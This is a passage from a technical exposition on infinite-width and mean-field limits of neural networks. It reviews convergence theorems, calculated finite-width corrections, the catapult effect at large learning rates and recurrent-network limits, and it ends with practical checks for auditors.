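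The first term doesn't require the number of neurons N to grow with the input dimension D, whereas an earlier theorem required N to be much larger than D. The second term, however, is small only if ε is much smaller than 1/D. Each step uses a new example, so a higher dimension requires more data rather than more neurons.

The factor e^(KT) is the main weakness. A finite sample of neurons gives a slightly wrong output, which pushes all the neurons slightly off course and makes the output worse. If errors can grow at rate K, they may reach e^(KT) times their original size. If K = 1 and we ignore the logarithm and z, keeping the first term below 0.1 takes about 740 neurons at T = 1, 2.2 million at T = 5 and 49 billion at T = 10. If the output weights learn too, the exponent becomes KT³, and T = 5 requires more than 10^110 neurons.

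Many tasks need long training. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) study targets that depend on a single hidden direction w* in d dimensions. A random neuron's alignment α with w* starts at about 1/√d and, for hard targets, hardly grows at first. In a simplified version of one of their cases, α grows at a rate of α³. For d = 100, α then starts near 0.1 and takes a time of about 50 to reach order one.

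The standard argument would assume that errors always grow at their fastest possible rate, which is 3, reached when α = 1. This gives a factor of e^150, or about 10^65. The actual factor is much smaller because a small displacement of a neuron grows in proportion to the neuron's speed, so it grows only 1,000-fold as α goes from 0.1 to 1. Neurons are very sensitive to errors only during the short time when they move fast. Glasgow and colleagues prove a general form of this observation and conclude that a polynomial number of neurons is enough when the training time is polynomial in d.

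Glasgow and colleagues also have to rule out a chain reaction in which one neuron's error grows, passes to a second neuron that starts moving later, grows again there, and so on. Their theorem therefore assumes that neurons far from the target direction have little influence on each other on average. It also assumes that the target is a small network with certain symmetries, and that neurons close to a target neuron are drawn towards it. They don't think all these conditions are necessary.

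For the single-direction task, the theorem requires d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) training examples, where k ≥ 4 measures how hard the direction is to detect. With d = 100 and k = 4, that is 10^104 neurons and 10^88 examples, so the numbers are only of theoretical interest. The theorem does control more than the loss, because it bounds the squared difference between the outputs of the finite network and those of the limit, averaged over inputs.

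Adding random noise to every gradient step also avoids the growing factor, because it makes the effect of past errors on the neurons gradually fade. Some bounds for this kind of training hold at all times, but Glasgow and colleagues point out that the condition behind these bounds tends to make the training time itself exponential.

### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, most weights connect one hidden neuron to another. The μP rules give these weights a starting size of about 1/√N, and a gradient step changes each by about 1/N. For N = 4,096, the starting size is 0.016 and the change is 0.00024. The starting weights have random signs, so 4,096 of them together contribute about √4,096 × 1/64 = 1 to a neuron's input. The changes all push that input in the same direction, so they contribute about 4,096 × 1/4,096 = 1. Training has therefore altered each weight by less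 than 2% but changed the neuron's input by about as much as its original size. An auditor who compares only the individual weights before and after training could mistake such a network for one in the kernel regime, but comparing the activations or the kernels would reveal the difference.

The method for calculating this limit is dynamical mean-field theory. Neurons in a layer are again independent draws from a distribution, but each draw is now the full history of a neuron's input on every training example at every training step. Two kinds of kernel determine the distribution. One compares activations in the layer below, and the other compares the error signals that come back from the layer above. Since these kernels are themselves averages over neurons, one has to guess the kernels, sample neurons from the resulting distribution, recompute the kernels from those neurons, and repeat until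 the kernels stop changing. For 100 examples and 100 training steps, each kernel has 100 million entries. The calculation gives the limit but not the width a network needs to come close to it.

Such bounds do exist for residual networks, in which every layer adds a small correction to a running vector of D numbers. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, considers L layers with M hidden neurons each and scales every neuron's contribution by 1/(LM). After a fixed number of gradient steps, the output differs from its limit by at most order

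1/L + 1/√(LM)

for fixed D. The running vector adds up LM small contributions, so extra layers serve the same purpose as extra neurons. Even with a single neuron per layer, a network of 1,000 layers is within about 0.03 of the limit, constants aside. A very deep residual network can therefore behave as if it were infinitely wide.

If each layer is a small two-layer network, the second term becomes √D/√(LM). For D = 512, L = 100 and M = 2,048, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.05. The limit averages over the hidden neurons inside the layers, while the D coordinates of the running vector remain individual numbers.

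Transformers, the architecture of large language models, are residual networks too. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) treats attention heads, the units that move information between words, as the population. With L layers of H heads each, the error is of order 1/L + L^(−1/3) H^(−1/2), or about 0.05 for 64 layers of 64 heads. The bound holds uniformly over a bounded set of inputs, and its constants don't depend on the length of the text. AdamW, a standard training method, shrinks the weights a little at every step, and the proof uses this to keep them bounded. A simple extension of the earlier proofs would have given a bound that grows triply exponentially with the number of steps. But the theorem leaves out the neurons between attention layers, the normalization layers and the causal mask, which stops a model from using later words, so it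 doesn't cover today's chatbots.

Depth can also cause rare problems that don't appear in a typical network. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, study networks without nonlinearities, whose layers add corrections scaled by 1/√L, where L is the depth. After one ordinary gradient step, the output approaches a fixed value with high probability as the width N and depth grow together. Yet at any fixed width, the mean squared output goes to infinity with depth, because a few random initializations give enormous outputs. If one initialization in a million gave an output of a million, nearly every network would look normal, but the mean squared output would be at least a million. Clipping, which caps the size of each step, removes the problem, and the error is then of order 1/√N + 1/√L.

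| Theorem | Network | Error, leaving out constants | Training time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Two layers, fixed output weights | e^(KT)/√N in the loss, for small steps | Less than order log N |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Two layers, single-direction target | Small for N ≥ d^(13k) | Polynomial in d |
| Chizat | Residual network, M neurons per layer | 1/L + 1/√(LM) | Fixed number of steps |
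| Gibson and Reisinger | Attention-only transformer, no causal mask | 1/L + L^(−1/3) H^(−1/2) | AdamW training |
| Zhang and Hayou | Linear residual network | 1/√N + 1/√L | Fixed number of clipped steps |

### What infinite width lets a network learn

All these theorems follow a finite network through training. Vaintrob and Hänni instead ask whether an infinitely wide network learns the same tasks as a network of moderate size. If it could learn tasks that no moderate-sized network can, its mechanisms would be a poor guide to those of real networks.

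Their learner is Bayesian. Its weights start with a normal distribution, called the prior. The learner then multiplies each network's probability by e^(−Nβ × training error), where β is a constant, and draws a network from the resulting distribution, which is called posterior sampling. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The scaling is γ = 1, and the depth stays fixed.

The central quantity is the reduced entropy of a target function y:

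s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) log P(a random network of width N has mean squared error at most ε),

where the limit takes N to infinity. In other words, the probability of hitting the target by chance falls roughly as e^(−Ns), so s is the cost per neuron of representing the target. In the four-kinds example, suppose a random neuron is close enough to any given kind with probability 0.001. The chance that all N neurons fall into the four groups in equal shares is then about e^(−5.5N), since log(1/0.004) = 5.5. The reduced entropy of the product x₁x₂ is therefore at most about 5.5 at the accuracy this gives.

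The main theorem concerns families of targets, one for each input dimension d. The following are equivalent, where "polynomial" always means polynomial in d:

- The infinite-width learner reaches a small error on new inputs from a polynomial number of examples.
- A learner of some polynomial width does so too.
- Some network with polynomial width and polynomially large weights computes the target with a small error.
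- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

Infinite-width networks can thus compute the same tasks as networks of polynomial size. Kernel methods cannot compute some of these tasks, such as parities of many positions.

The theorem concerns posterior sampling, and gradient descent may behave very differently. The guarantee described earlier for gradient descent on parities of k positions required about d^(k−1) examples, which is no longer polynomial in d if k grows with d. The Bayesian learner still succeeds with polynomially many examples in that case. The theorem does not show that ordinary training finds every solution that a small network can express.

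### Copying neurons to widen a network

One half of the proof starts from a small network and builds a wide one that computes the same function. The construction replaces every hidden neuron with k copies, and each weight matrix W between hidden layers with a k-by-k arrangement of blocks, each equal to W/k. Every copy receives k inputs for every one the original received, each with a weight k times smaller, so its total input is unchanged.

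Take k = 2 and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). Listing the copies of each neuron next to each other, the new matrix is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the activations in the layer below are (3, 1), the original neurons receive 5 and −1. With the copied activations (3, 3, 1, 1), the new neurons receive 5, 5, −1 and −1. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, also stays the same, because each entry Wᵢⱼ becomes k² entries equal to Wᵢⱼ/k, whose squares add up to Wᵢⱼ². In this example, the squared entries sum to 6 both before and after copying. The copies keep their original input and output weights, and the output doesn't change because it is an average over neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni write 1/√k instead of 1/k because their formula for a neuron's input already divides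 by the square root of the width.

An exact copy has probability zero under the prior, so the proof allows each copied quantity a small error r. For a small network of width n, the proof constrains at most d + n + 1 quantities per neuron, whatever the width N of the large network. The remaining weights stay random but barely matter, because within each group of copies they add up to zero and the copies have almost identical activations. The negative log of the prior probability is then about (d + n + 1) log(1/r) per neuron, plus a term for the size of the weights. For d = 20, n = 50 and r = 0.01, the first term is 327. The total per neuron doesn't depend on N, so a small network always implies a limited reduced entropy.

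Copying neurons preserves the output on every input, the kernel of every layer and the distribution of neurons, but it reduces the effect of removing a single neuron. With 1,000 copies, deleting one neuron in the last hidden layer has a thousandth of the original effect. One can still learn from the wide network what the neuron computes, but not that the small network depended on that one neuron.

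### Sampling neurons to narrow a network

The other half of the proof goes from the infinite network back to a finite one by keeping only a random sample of neurons. This is easy for the last hidden layer. If every neuron's term lies between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of N sampled terms differs from the true average on a given input by more than δ with probability at most 2e^(−Nδ²/2). The probability that this happens on at least one of the 2^d inputs is at most 2^d times that bound. For δ = 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, d = 20 takes about 15,000 neurons and d = 100 takes about 60,000. The number of neurons grows only fourfold, even though there are about 10^30 inputs when d = 100, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs.

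Earlier layers are harder because each neuron there receives input from infinitely many others through weights that training has changed. Vaintrob and Hänni split every layer's kernel into its eigenvectors. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 can be 0.01 or larger. They rebuild the few "active" directions, those with large eigenvalues, from the sampled neurons. They then replace the many remaining "lazy" directions with fresh random noise and show that this hardly changes the output.

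The result is a network of polynomial width whose output is within δ of the infinite network's output on every input. This is much stronger than a small average error, and it lets us use the infinite network to bound how often the finite network produces rare outputs. With δ = 0.05, the share of inputs on which the finite network's output exceeds 0.9 lies between the shares on which the infinite network's output exceeds 0.95 and 0.85. The δ bound also holds for inputs that an attacker picks after studying the network.

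The infinite network generalizes because its function is almost identical to that of a small network with polynomially many bounded weights. If such a small network fits polynomially many random examples well, it also does well on new ones.

### What the theorem implies for explanations

The proof constructs the small network, and the theorem doesn't show that it is the network that training produced. For learners of polynomial width, the guarantee covers only the average error on new inputs. With labels of 1 and −1, a network with a mean squared error of 0.01 can still give the wrong sign on up to 1% of inputs, and the finite and infinite networks may get different inputs wrong.

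The mechanism can also differ. The small network is built with new random noise in its lazy directions, so its hidden layers aren't a scaled-down copy of the infinite network's, even though the two networks agree everywhere. The infinite-width learner can also have more than one mechanism. Vaintrob and Hänni note that the limit is in general a mixture of several self-consistent solutions, each with its own kernels. To explain a trained network with one of these solutions, an auditor has to show that the network's own kernels match that solution's.

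The theorem does remove one objection to infinite-width explanations, that their mechanisms might work only with unlimited neurons. For the learner it covers, some network of polynomial size computes the same function. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and an auditor needs to know what a particular network does.

Vaintrob and Hänni's proof also requires a bounded activation function and inputs drawn uniformly from lists of 1s and −1s. They don't claim that ordinary training algorithms reach the Bayesian posterior or that their constants are practical, and they leave general finite widths to a companion paper. Depth is the most serious restriction, because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to it. If a bound were 100^L for a network with L layers, it would be a million for 3 layers and 10^100 for 50.

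### Whether the function determines the neurons

An explanation in terms of learned features would be more convincing if a network's function allowed only one distribution of neurons. Xodarev (2025) claims this for two-layer networks in a May 2026 version of *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*. According to the paper, two distributions in a certain class give the same function only if they agree up to symmetries of single neurons, such as flipping the signs of both the input and output weights of a tanh neuron. A second theorem states that long training leaves the active neurons at a small number of points, which one could read as a list of features.

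The first claim is false as stated. Suppose every neuron in one network has the same input weights w and an output weight a of 2. A second network has the same input weights, but half its neurons have an output weight of 1 and the other half 3. Both networks compute 2φ(w·x), yet no symmetry of single neurons turns one distribution of weights into the other. The function determines only the average of aφ(w·x) over neurons, but a step in the proof also needs averages of products of such terms. In this example, the average of a² is 4 in the first network and 5 in the second.

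Even if each set of input weights has a single output weight, different distributions of neurons can give the same function. For example, half the neurons at w₁ and half at w₂, all with output weight 2, give the same function as a quarter at w₁ with output weight 4 and three quarters at w₂ with output weight 4/3. Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the general case, in which one can change the distribution of input weights almost arbitrarily and compensate with the output weights.

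The claim about features also has problems. Its assumptions include a smooth activation function, noisy training and a target that a limited number of neurons can already approximate well. For objectives outside a special class, it also assumes the condition on noise that bounds for noisy training rely on. But noise spreads the neurons out, and Xodarev concedes that the limiting distribution is smooth instead of concentrated at points. For tanh, treating neurons that differ only by a sign flip as the same can't turn a smooth distribution into a finite list. The claim is then only that a few neurons could compute roughly the same function, which already follows from the assumption about the target.

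Distributions that give the same function can also differ in how well finite networks approximate it. Where φ(w·x) = 1, a network of 100 sampled neurons outputs exactly 2 if every output weight is 2, but its output has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the weights are drawn from the mixture of 1 and 3. Welper shows that for networks sampled from their limit, the expected squared error is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is inversely proportional to the layer's width and depends on how sensitive the later layers are to errors in that layer. Because different distributions can give the same outputs, an auditor has to measure the distribution of neurons from the trained network's weights, which are all available.

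## Calculated corrections for finite width and depth

The width conditions in the theorems are far too pessimistic to tell an auditor how wrong a limit is for a particular network. Physicists usually calculate an error of this kind term by term instead of bounding it. Averaged over random starts, an observable O in a network of width N has the value

⟨O⟩ = O_∞ + O₁/N + O₂/N² + …,

where O_∞ is the prediction of the limit and the coefficients O₁, O₂, … don't depend on the width. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, build a theory of deep networks on the first correction, O₁/N, and drop the rest. If O₁ is 40, the correction at N = 4,096 is about 0.01. The expansion can start from the kernel regime (γ = 1/2) or from the mean-field limit (γ = 1), and the choice affects where it fails.

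### What changes at order 1/N

Near the kernel limit, finite width N has several effects of order 1/N. The outputs of a random network are no longer exactly Gaussian, and the NTK varies between random initializations and changes during training.

The first effect is easy to calculate for an untrained ReLU network with one hidden layer. Given the hidden weights, the output on x is exactly normal because the output weights are normal. Its variance is K(x, x), the average squared activation, which varies between random initializations. If a ReLU neuron's input is standard normal, its activation has a mean square of 1/2 and a mean fourth power of 3/2. The variance of the squared activation, relative to its squared mean, is therefore (3/2 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 5. Averaging over N neurons reduces this relative variance to 5/N for K(x, x). Over random initializations, the output is a mixture of normal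 distributions with slightly different variances, so it has heavier tails than a single normal distribution.

The size of the correction depends on the observable. The variance of the output matches the infinite-width prediction exactly, but the probability that the output exceeds five standard deviations is larger than predicted by a fraction of about 357/N, or 9% at N = 4,096. At N = 100, the first correction is 3.6 times the leading term, so the series is useless for this probability, though it still works well for the variance.

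### A chain of kernels

The movement of the NTK during training follows from a chain of equations. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, and Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derived it independently. With squared loss, very small steps and time measured in units of the learning rate, the chain begins

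df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = −Σ Θ₃(x, x′, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

dΘ₃(x, x′, x″)/dt = −Σ Θ₄(x, x′, x″, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

where the sums run over the training examples. Each new kernel measures how a gradient step on one more example changes the kernel before it. For instance, Θ₃ is the sum over all weights of ∂Θ(x, x′)/∂θ times ∂f(x″)/∂θ. The chain never ends, so it determines nothing until one cuts it off somewhere.

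A small model that we can solve completely shows where to cut. It has no nonlinearity and a single training input, x = 1:

f = (1/√N) Σ aᵢwᵢ.

Its NTK is Θ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), which starts near 2. Differentiating gives

Θ₃ = 4f/N, Θ₄ = 4Θ/N, Θ₅ = 16f/N², Θ₆ = 16Θ/N².

The kernels come in pairs, and each pair is smaller than the one before by a factor of order N. To find f and Θ to order 1/N, we can therefore set Θ₅ and all later kernels to zero. Then Θ₄ keeps its initial value, Θ₃ follows from Θ₄, and Θ follows from Θ₃. We can take the errors f(xⱼ) − yⱼ in these equations from the infinite-width solution, because more accurate errors would change the result only at order 1/N².

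Dyer and Gur-Ari carry out these integrals for general networks. Their rule for the powers of N is proven for deep linear networks and some other cases, but is a conjecture for deep nonlinear networks. They checked it on networks with three hidden layers, using 1,000 random starts at each of seven widths from 128 to 8,192. For the quantity that sets how fast the NTK initially changes, the rule predicts a decline as N^(−1). The fitted exponents were −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh.

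Huang and Yau proved that the truncated chain works for deep networks with smooth activation functions, provided every small set of training inputs is linearly independent. If the chain stops after p levels, the error in the outputs falls with width N as N^(−p/2) but grows with training time t at least as fast as t^p. The guarantee lasts for a time of at most order √N, however many levels are kept, and it ends earlier if the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is small. The theorem therefore gives little information about the patterns a network learns last.

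### Depth divided by width

So far, we have treated the depth L as a constant absorbed into the coefficients. In a plain feedforward network these coefficients grow with L, so the first correction is of order L/N.

The ReLU calculation shows why. Every layer multiplies the squared length of the vector of activations by a random factor whose relative variance is about 5/N. The layers have independent weights, so after L layers the mean square of this product, divided by its squared mean, is

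(1 + 5/N)^L ≈ e^(5L/N).

Widening the network makes each factor less random, while deepening it multiplies more of them together.

The NTK contains similar products. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved for random ReLU networks that

E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≃ e^(5L/N).

The 5 in the exponent is exact. The sign ≃ means that the ratio of the two sides lies between two universal constants. The right-hand side is 1.012 for 10 layers of 4,096 neurons and 148 for 100 layers of 100 neurons.

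Because of the unknown factor, one can't read 1.012 as a relative variance of 1.2%. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, removed this uncertainty. With r = L/N, the usual ReLU initialization and an input dimension much smaller than the width, the ratio for large networks is

(e^(5r)/2r) × [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/4r].

| Network | r = L/N | e^(5r) | Ratio from the exact formula | Standard deviation of the NTK relative to its mean |
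|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 4,096 neurons | 0.0024 | 1.012 | 1.009 | 9% |
| 100 layers of 100 neurons | 1 | 148 | 56 | 740% |

For the deep narrow network, the average NTK is a poor description of almost every individual network, because most random initializations give an NTK below the average and a few give one far above it. Seleznova and Kutyniok compared their predictions with 500 random initializations at widths of 100, 200 and 500 and found close agreement.

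The NTK of a deep narrow network also changes more after one gradient step. According to Hanin and Nica, the relative change in its mean after a step on a single example is, up to constants, the learning rate times (L²/(Nd)) e^(5L/N), where d is the input dimension. For d = 784, this expression equals the learning rate times 0.00003 for the wide network and 19 for the narrow one.

Roberts and Yaida conclude that a first-order theory is accurate if L/N is small but not zero. If L/N is large, networks with different random initializations differ so much that no simple description of the typical network exists. The rule depends on how the layers are initialized and connected. Seleznova and Kutyniok show that with smaller initial weights the NTK of a deep network becomes nearly deterministic, but the gradients then shrink exponentially with depth. In the residual networks that Chizat studied,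 extra depth even brings the network closer to its limit. For a plain ReLU network, an auditor can rule out the infinite-width NTK as a description if 5L/N is near 1.

### Computing the coefficients with diagrams

Calculating the value of a correction, rather than just its order in L/N, requires averaging products of many random weights, and the algebra quickly becomes unmanageable. Particle physicists organize similar calculations with Feynman diagrams. Each diagram is a graph that stands for one term in the answer, and fixed rules give the term's power of 1/N and its formula. Adding the terms for every diagram allowed at the desired order gives the correction. Dyer and Gur-Ari used diagrams only to find powers of N. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) extends them to give the coefficients as well.

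The first correction to the mean NTK can be calculated layer by layer from five diagrams. One carries forward the NTK correction from the layer below, and another carries forward the correction to the covariance of the neurons' inputs. The other three account for the non-Gaussian part of those inputs and for their correlation with the NTK.

Guillen and colleagues solved the equations numerically for four-layer networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They compared the results with averages over 100,000 random networks for the NTK and a million for the covariance. The corrected predictions agreed closely with the samples at widths above about 20, where the uncorrected limit was visibly off. They also multiplied the deviation from the limit by N to isolate the coefficient O₁. The result approached the calculated value as the width grew.

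For ReLU, the method gives no finite-width correction to the mean of Θ(x, x) at any order in 1/N, although it does give corrections to entries for two different inputs. Samples of five million networks confirmed this. The spread of Θ(x, x) still grows as e^(5L/N), so someone who checked only the mean would find perfect agreement with the limit even for the network of 100 layers and 100 neurons.

These checks concern fully connected networks before training. The diagrams also cover the higher kernels that govern the first changes during training, but Guillen and colleagues did not test predictions for trained networks. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because several of the quantities depend on four inputs at once. With 1,000 inputs, there are 10^12 combinations before symmetries are used to reduce the number.

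### Corrections around the mean-field limit

In the mean-field limit, features already change at infinite width, so finite-width corrections don't have to account for all feature learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field*, calculate what remains. They collect the outputs and kernels at all training times into one long list q, whose probability over random starts has the form

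p(q) ∝ e^(N S(q)).

For large N, nearly all the probability lies close to the infinite-width solution, where S peaks. The curvature of S at the peak determines the spread around it. If the peak is sharply curved, different random starts give almost the same result. The derivation is a physicist's calculation rather than a proof.

The two expansions predict different kinds of variation:

| Observable | Around the kernel limit (γ = 1/2) | Around the mean-field limit (γ = 1) |
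|---|---|---|
| Output on a given input | Variance of order 1 over random starts | Variance of order 1/N |
| Entry of the NTK | Variance of order 1/N | Variance of order 1/N |
| Change of the NTK in training | Of order 1/N | Of order 1 |
| Activation of one neuron | Variance of order 1 | Variance of order 1 |

Neither expansion makes a single neuron predictable, however wide the layer is.

Finite width also shifts the average output by an amount of order 1/N. If the limit predicts an error of Δ on some input, the expected squared error of one finite network is

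(Δ + b/N)² + v/N,

where b/N is the shift and v/N the variance. Averaging the outputs of S independently trained networks divides the variance by S but leaves the shift alone. Suppose Δ = 0.1, b/N = 0.05 and v/N = 0.01. One network then has an expected squared error of 0.0325, and an average of eight has 0.0238. Even infinitely many networks would only get it down to 0.0225, compared with 0.01 in the limit. An average over many narrow networks is therefore not the same as one very wide network. Bordelon and Pehlevan saw such a shift in image classifiers, where narrower networks learned more slowly even after averaging.

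Experiments on 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example, tested the variance formulas. The squared deviations from the limit fell as 1/N, as predicted. The variance of the output on the training example first rose, then vanished as the networks fitted it. On a test input, some variance remained, but it was smaller when the features changed more, so strong feature learning can bring a network closer to its mean-field limit.

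The approximation gets worse as the number of training examples grows. In a two-layer linear network trained on m mutually perpendicular inputs, the shift adds a term of order 1/N to the total training error, while the variance adds a term of order m/N. Each example adds its own random error, so the first correction is no longer enough once m is comparable to N. Most practical networks have far more training examples than neurons per layer, but those examples resemble one another, so this model probably exaggerates the problem.

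Computation is a harder limit. For 100 examples and 100 training steps, the covariance matrix of a single kernel's entries contains 10^16 numbers. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore solve their equations only in special cases, such as two-layer and deep linear networks.

### Strong feature learning

The small linear model shows exactly how the expansion around the kernel limit fails when features change a lot. Suppose that f starts at 0, Θ starts at 2, and the target is y. The first two equations of the chain give dΘ/df = 4f/(NΘ), so at the end of training

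Θ = 2√(1 + y²/N) = 2 (1 + y²/(2N) − y⁴/(8N²) + …).

For N = 100 and y = 5, the exact value is 2.24 and the first correction gives 2.25. For y = 20, the exact value is 4.47. The first correction gives 6, and adding the second, third and fourth in turn gives 2, 10 and −10. Each added term makes the prediction worse because the series converges only if y² is at most N.

The mean-field limit describes a target of order √N. Dividing the output by another factor of √N turns this target into one of order 1 with γ = 1. The leading term in that limit already contains the whole square root. An auditor who finds that the NTK has doubled during training should therefore switch to the mean-field expansion instead of calculating more terms around the kernel limit.

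### Learning rates above the stability threshold

The equations so far assume very small steps. In the kernel regime, gradient descent with squared loss becomes unstable if the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, because each step then overshoots the target by more than the previous error. According to the infinite-width theory, the loss should then grow forever.

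Finite networks often recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain this with the small linear model and a target of 0. For steps of any size, its exact update equations are

f ← f (1 − ηΘ + η²f²/N),

Θ ← Θ + (ηf²/N) (ηΘ − 4).

At first, f²/N is tiny and Θ barely changes. But if η lies between 2/Θ and 4/Θ, the output grows at every step until f² is comparable to N. Θ then falls sharply, as the second equation shows. Once Θ is below 2/η, training becomes stable and the error goes to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

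With N = 10,000, η = 1.5, f = 1 and Θ = 2 at the start, the equations give the following:

| Step | Size of the output | Exact NTK | NTK with the first correction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 57 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.26 | −1.28 |
| Many | 0 | 0.15 | Falls without limit |

The first correction is very accurate for five steps. Three steps later, it predicts a negative NTK, which is impossible because the NTK is a sum of squares. The coefficient of 1/N grows about fourfold at each step, so the series is accurate at any fixed step if the network is wide enough, but it fails after a number of steps proportional to log N. Making the network 100 times as wide delays the failure by only about three steps.

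In experiments, Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same behaviour in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss. For ReLU networks, the largest learning rate that still worked was about 12/λ instead of 4/λ, and learning rates above the threshold often gave the best test accuracy. Bahri and colleagues add that the boundary between the two kinds of training becomes sharper as networks get wider, like a phase transition in physics. The episode usually ends within the first 100 steps, so an auditor who looks only at the later loss curve could miss that the starting kernel no longer applies.

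An infinite-width theory can remain accurate at large learning rates. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained networks of width 500 under the mean-field scaling, with a learning rate η so large that the NTK rose to about 2/η and then oscillated around that value. The infinite-width equations predicted this well, and the variance between random initializations fell during training.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence, so a long input makes it very deep. It also repeats the same error at each step, whereas each layer of a feedforward network has new random weights, so the layers' errors partly cancel.

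Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, solves the simplest case exactly. A state vector of N numbers is multiplied again and again by one random N × N matrix with complex entries of variance 1/N. At infinite width, the mean squared length of the vector stays constant. At finite width, after k = c√N steps, it is larger by a factor that approaches

(2/c²) sinh(c²/2).

For N = 10,000, the exact formula gives a factor of 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and 177 after 400. The infinite-width prediction thus fails after on the order of √N steps. A feedforward network of the same width would need thousands of layers before finite width had a comparable effect, and even then it would mainly change the variation between random initializations, not the average.

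When Seleznova's exact formula is expanded in powers of 1/N, the term of order 1/N is zero. The first nonzero correction after k steps is about k⁴/(24N²), which is 0.04 after 100 steps and exceeds 1 after about 220. Anyone who calculated only the 1/N term would conclude that the limit was exact. A small 1/N term is therefore good evidence that the limit is accurate only if one also knows how the next term grows.

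Gradients that pass backwards through the sequence grow by the same factor. The growth was faster in simulations with real-valued weights and faster still with ReLU, while feedforward versions of these networks stayed close to the infinite-width prediction. These results concern random starting weights. Training could reduce or increase the growth, and models built for long sequences often use other initializations.

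### Why a series can miss an abrupt transition

An expansion around one state uses only information from near that state. This is a problem when training leads to specialization, in which a few neurons come to represent a task feature and the rest do not.

In posterior sampling, for example, suppose the probability of a network state has the form e^(N S(q)) and S has two peaks, one for unspecialized networks and one for networks in which a group of neurons has specialized. More training data raises the specialized peak. With N = 1,000, a specialized peak that is lower than the other by 0.01 has a relative weight of e^(−10), so almost every sampled network is unspecialized. If it is higher by 0.01, its relative weight is e^10, or about 22,000, and almost every sampled network is specialized. A series around the unspecialized peak uses only that peak's height and curvature, which may barely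 change between these two cases.

Calculating more terms doesn't help, because a contribution such as e^(−0.01N) falls faster than any power of 1/N, so its coefficient is zero at every order. The series correctly describes networks near the unspecialized peak, but it can't show that hardly any networks are still there. Finding the transition requires solving for the specialized state separately and comparing the heights of the two peaks.

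Under gradient descent, the transition happens with longer training instead of more data, and the mathematics resembles that of the catapult effect. Suppose a neuron's squared alignment with a useful direction starts at 1/N and grows as e^(2t)/N. For N = 4,096, it is 0.0002 at t = 0, 0.013 at t = 2 and 0.73 at t = 4. At any fixed time, this is a correction of order 1/N, but its coefficient grows exponentially until the neuron has specialized. A first-order theory that fits early training can therefore fail soon afterwards.

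### Checks an auditor could run

**Size of the first correction.** For a plain ReLU network, 5L/N gives a quick estimate of the first correction to the NTK. For other observables, an auditor who can retrain the network can do so at widths N, 2N and 4N, averaging each result over several random starts. If the 1/N term dominates, the change from 2N to 4N is half the change from N to 2N. Average outputs of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.775 fit this pattern and point to a limit of 0.80, so the correction at width N is −0.10, which the auditor can compare with the tolerance. If the change doesn't halve, the first correction is not enough, even if it is small.

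To measure how much the kernel changes during training, the auditor computes the NTK on a few hundred inputs at the start, at several points in the first 100 steps and at the end, then divides the size of the change by the size of the starting kernel. A change of 1% supports an expansion around the kernel limit, while a change of 100% requires the mean-field expansion. The auditor can also compare the learning rate with 2/λ, because a catapult is likely above this threshold. The final weights alone are not enough for this check, so the auditor should ask the developer for early checkpoints.

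Another test is how much results vary between random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Under the mean-field scaling, doubling the width should halve the variance of an output between seeds. Under the kernel scaling, the variance of the outputs doesn't vanish, so the test applies to entries of the NTK instead. The auditor should also plot the individual results, since two separate clusters suggest that only some of the networks have specialized. But if only 5% of random starts lead to a different mechanism, there is about a 60% chance that ten seeds will all miss it.

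## Experiments that train the same network at several widths

Nobody can solve the mean-field equations for a network trained on a million photographs, and expansions in 1/N become unreliable over long training. So for realistic networks, the main evidence comes from experiments that train the same network at several widths and check whether an observable converges as the width increases.

### The widest network as a stand-in for the limit

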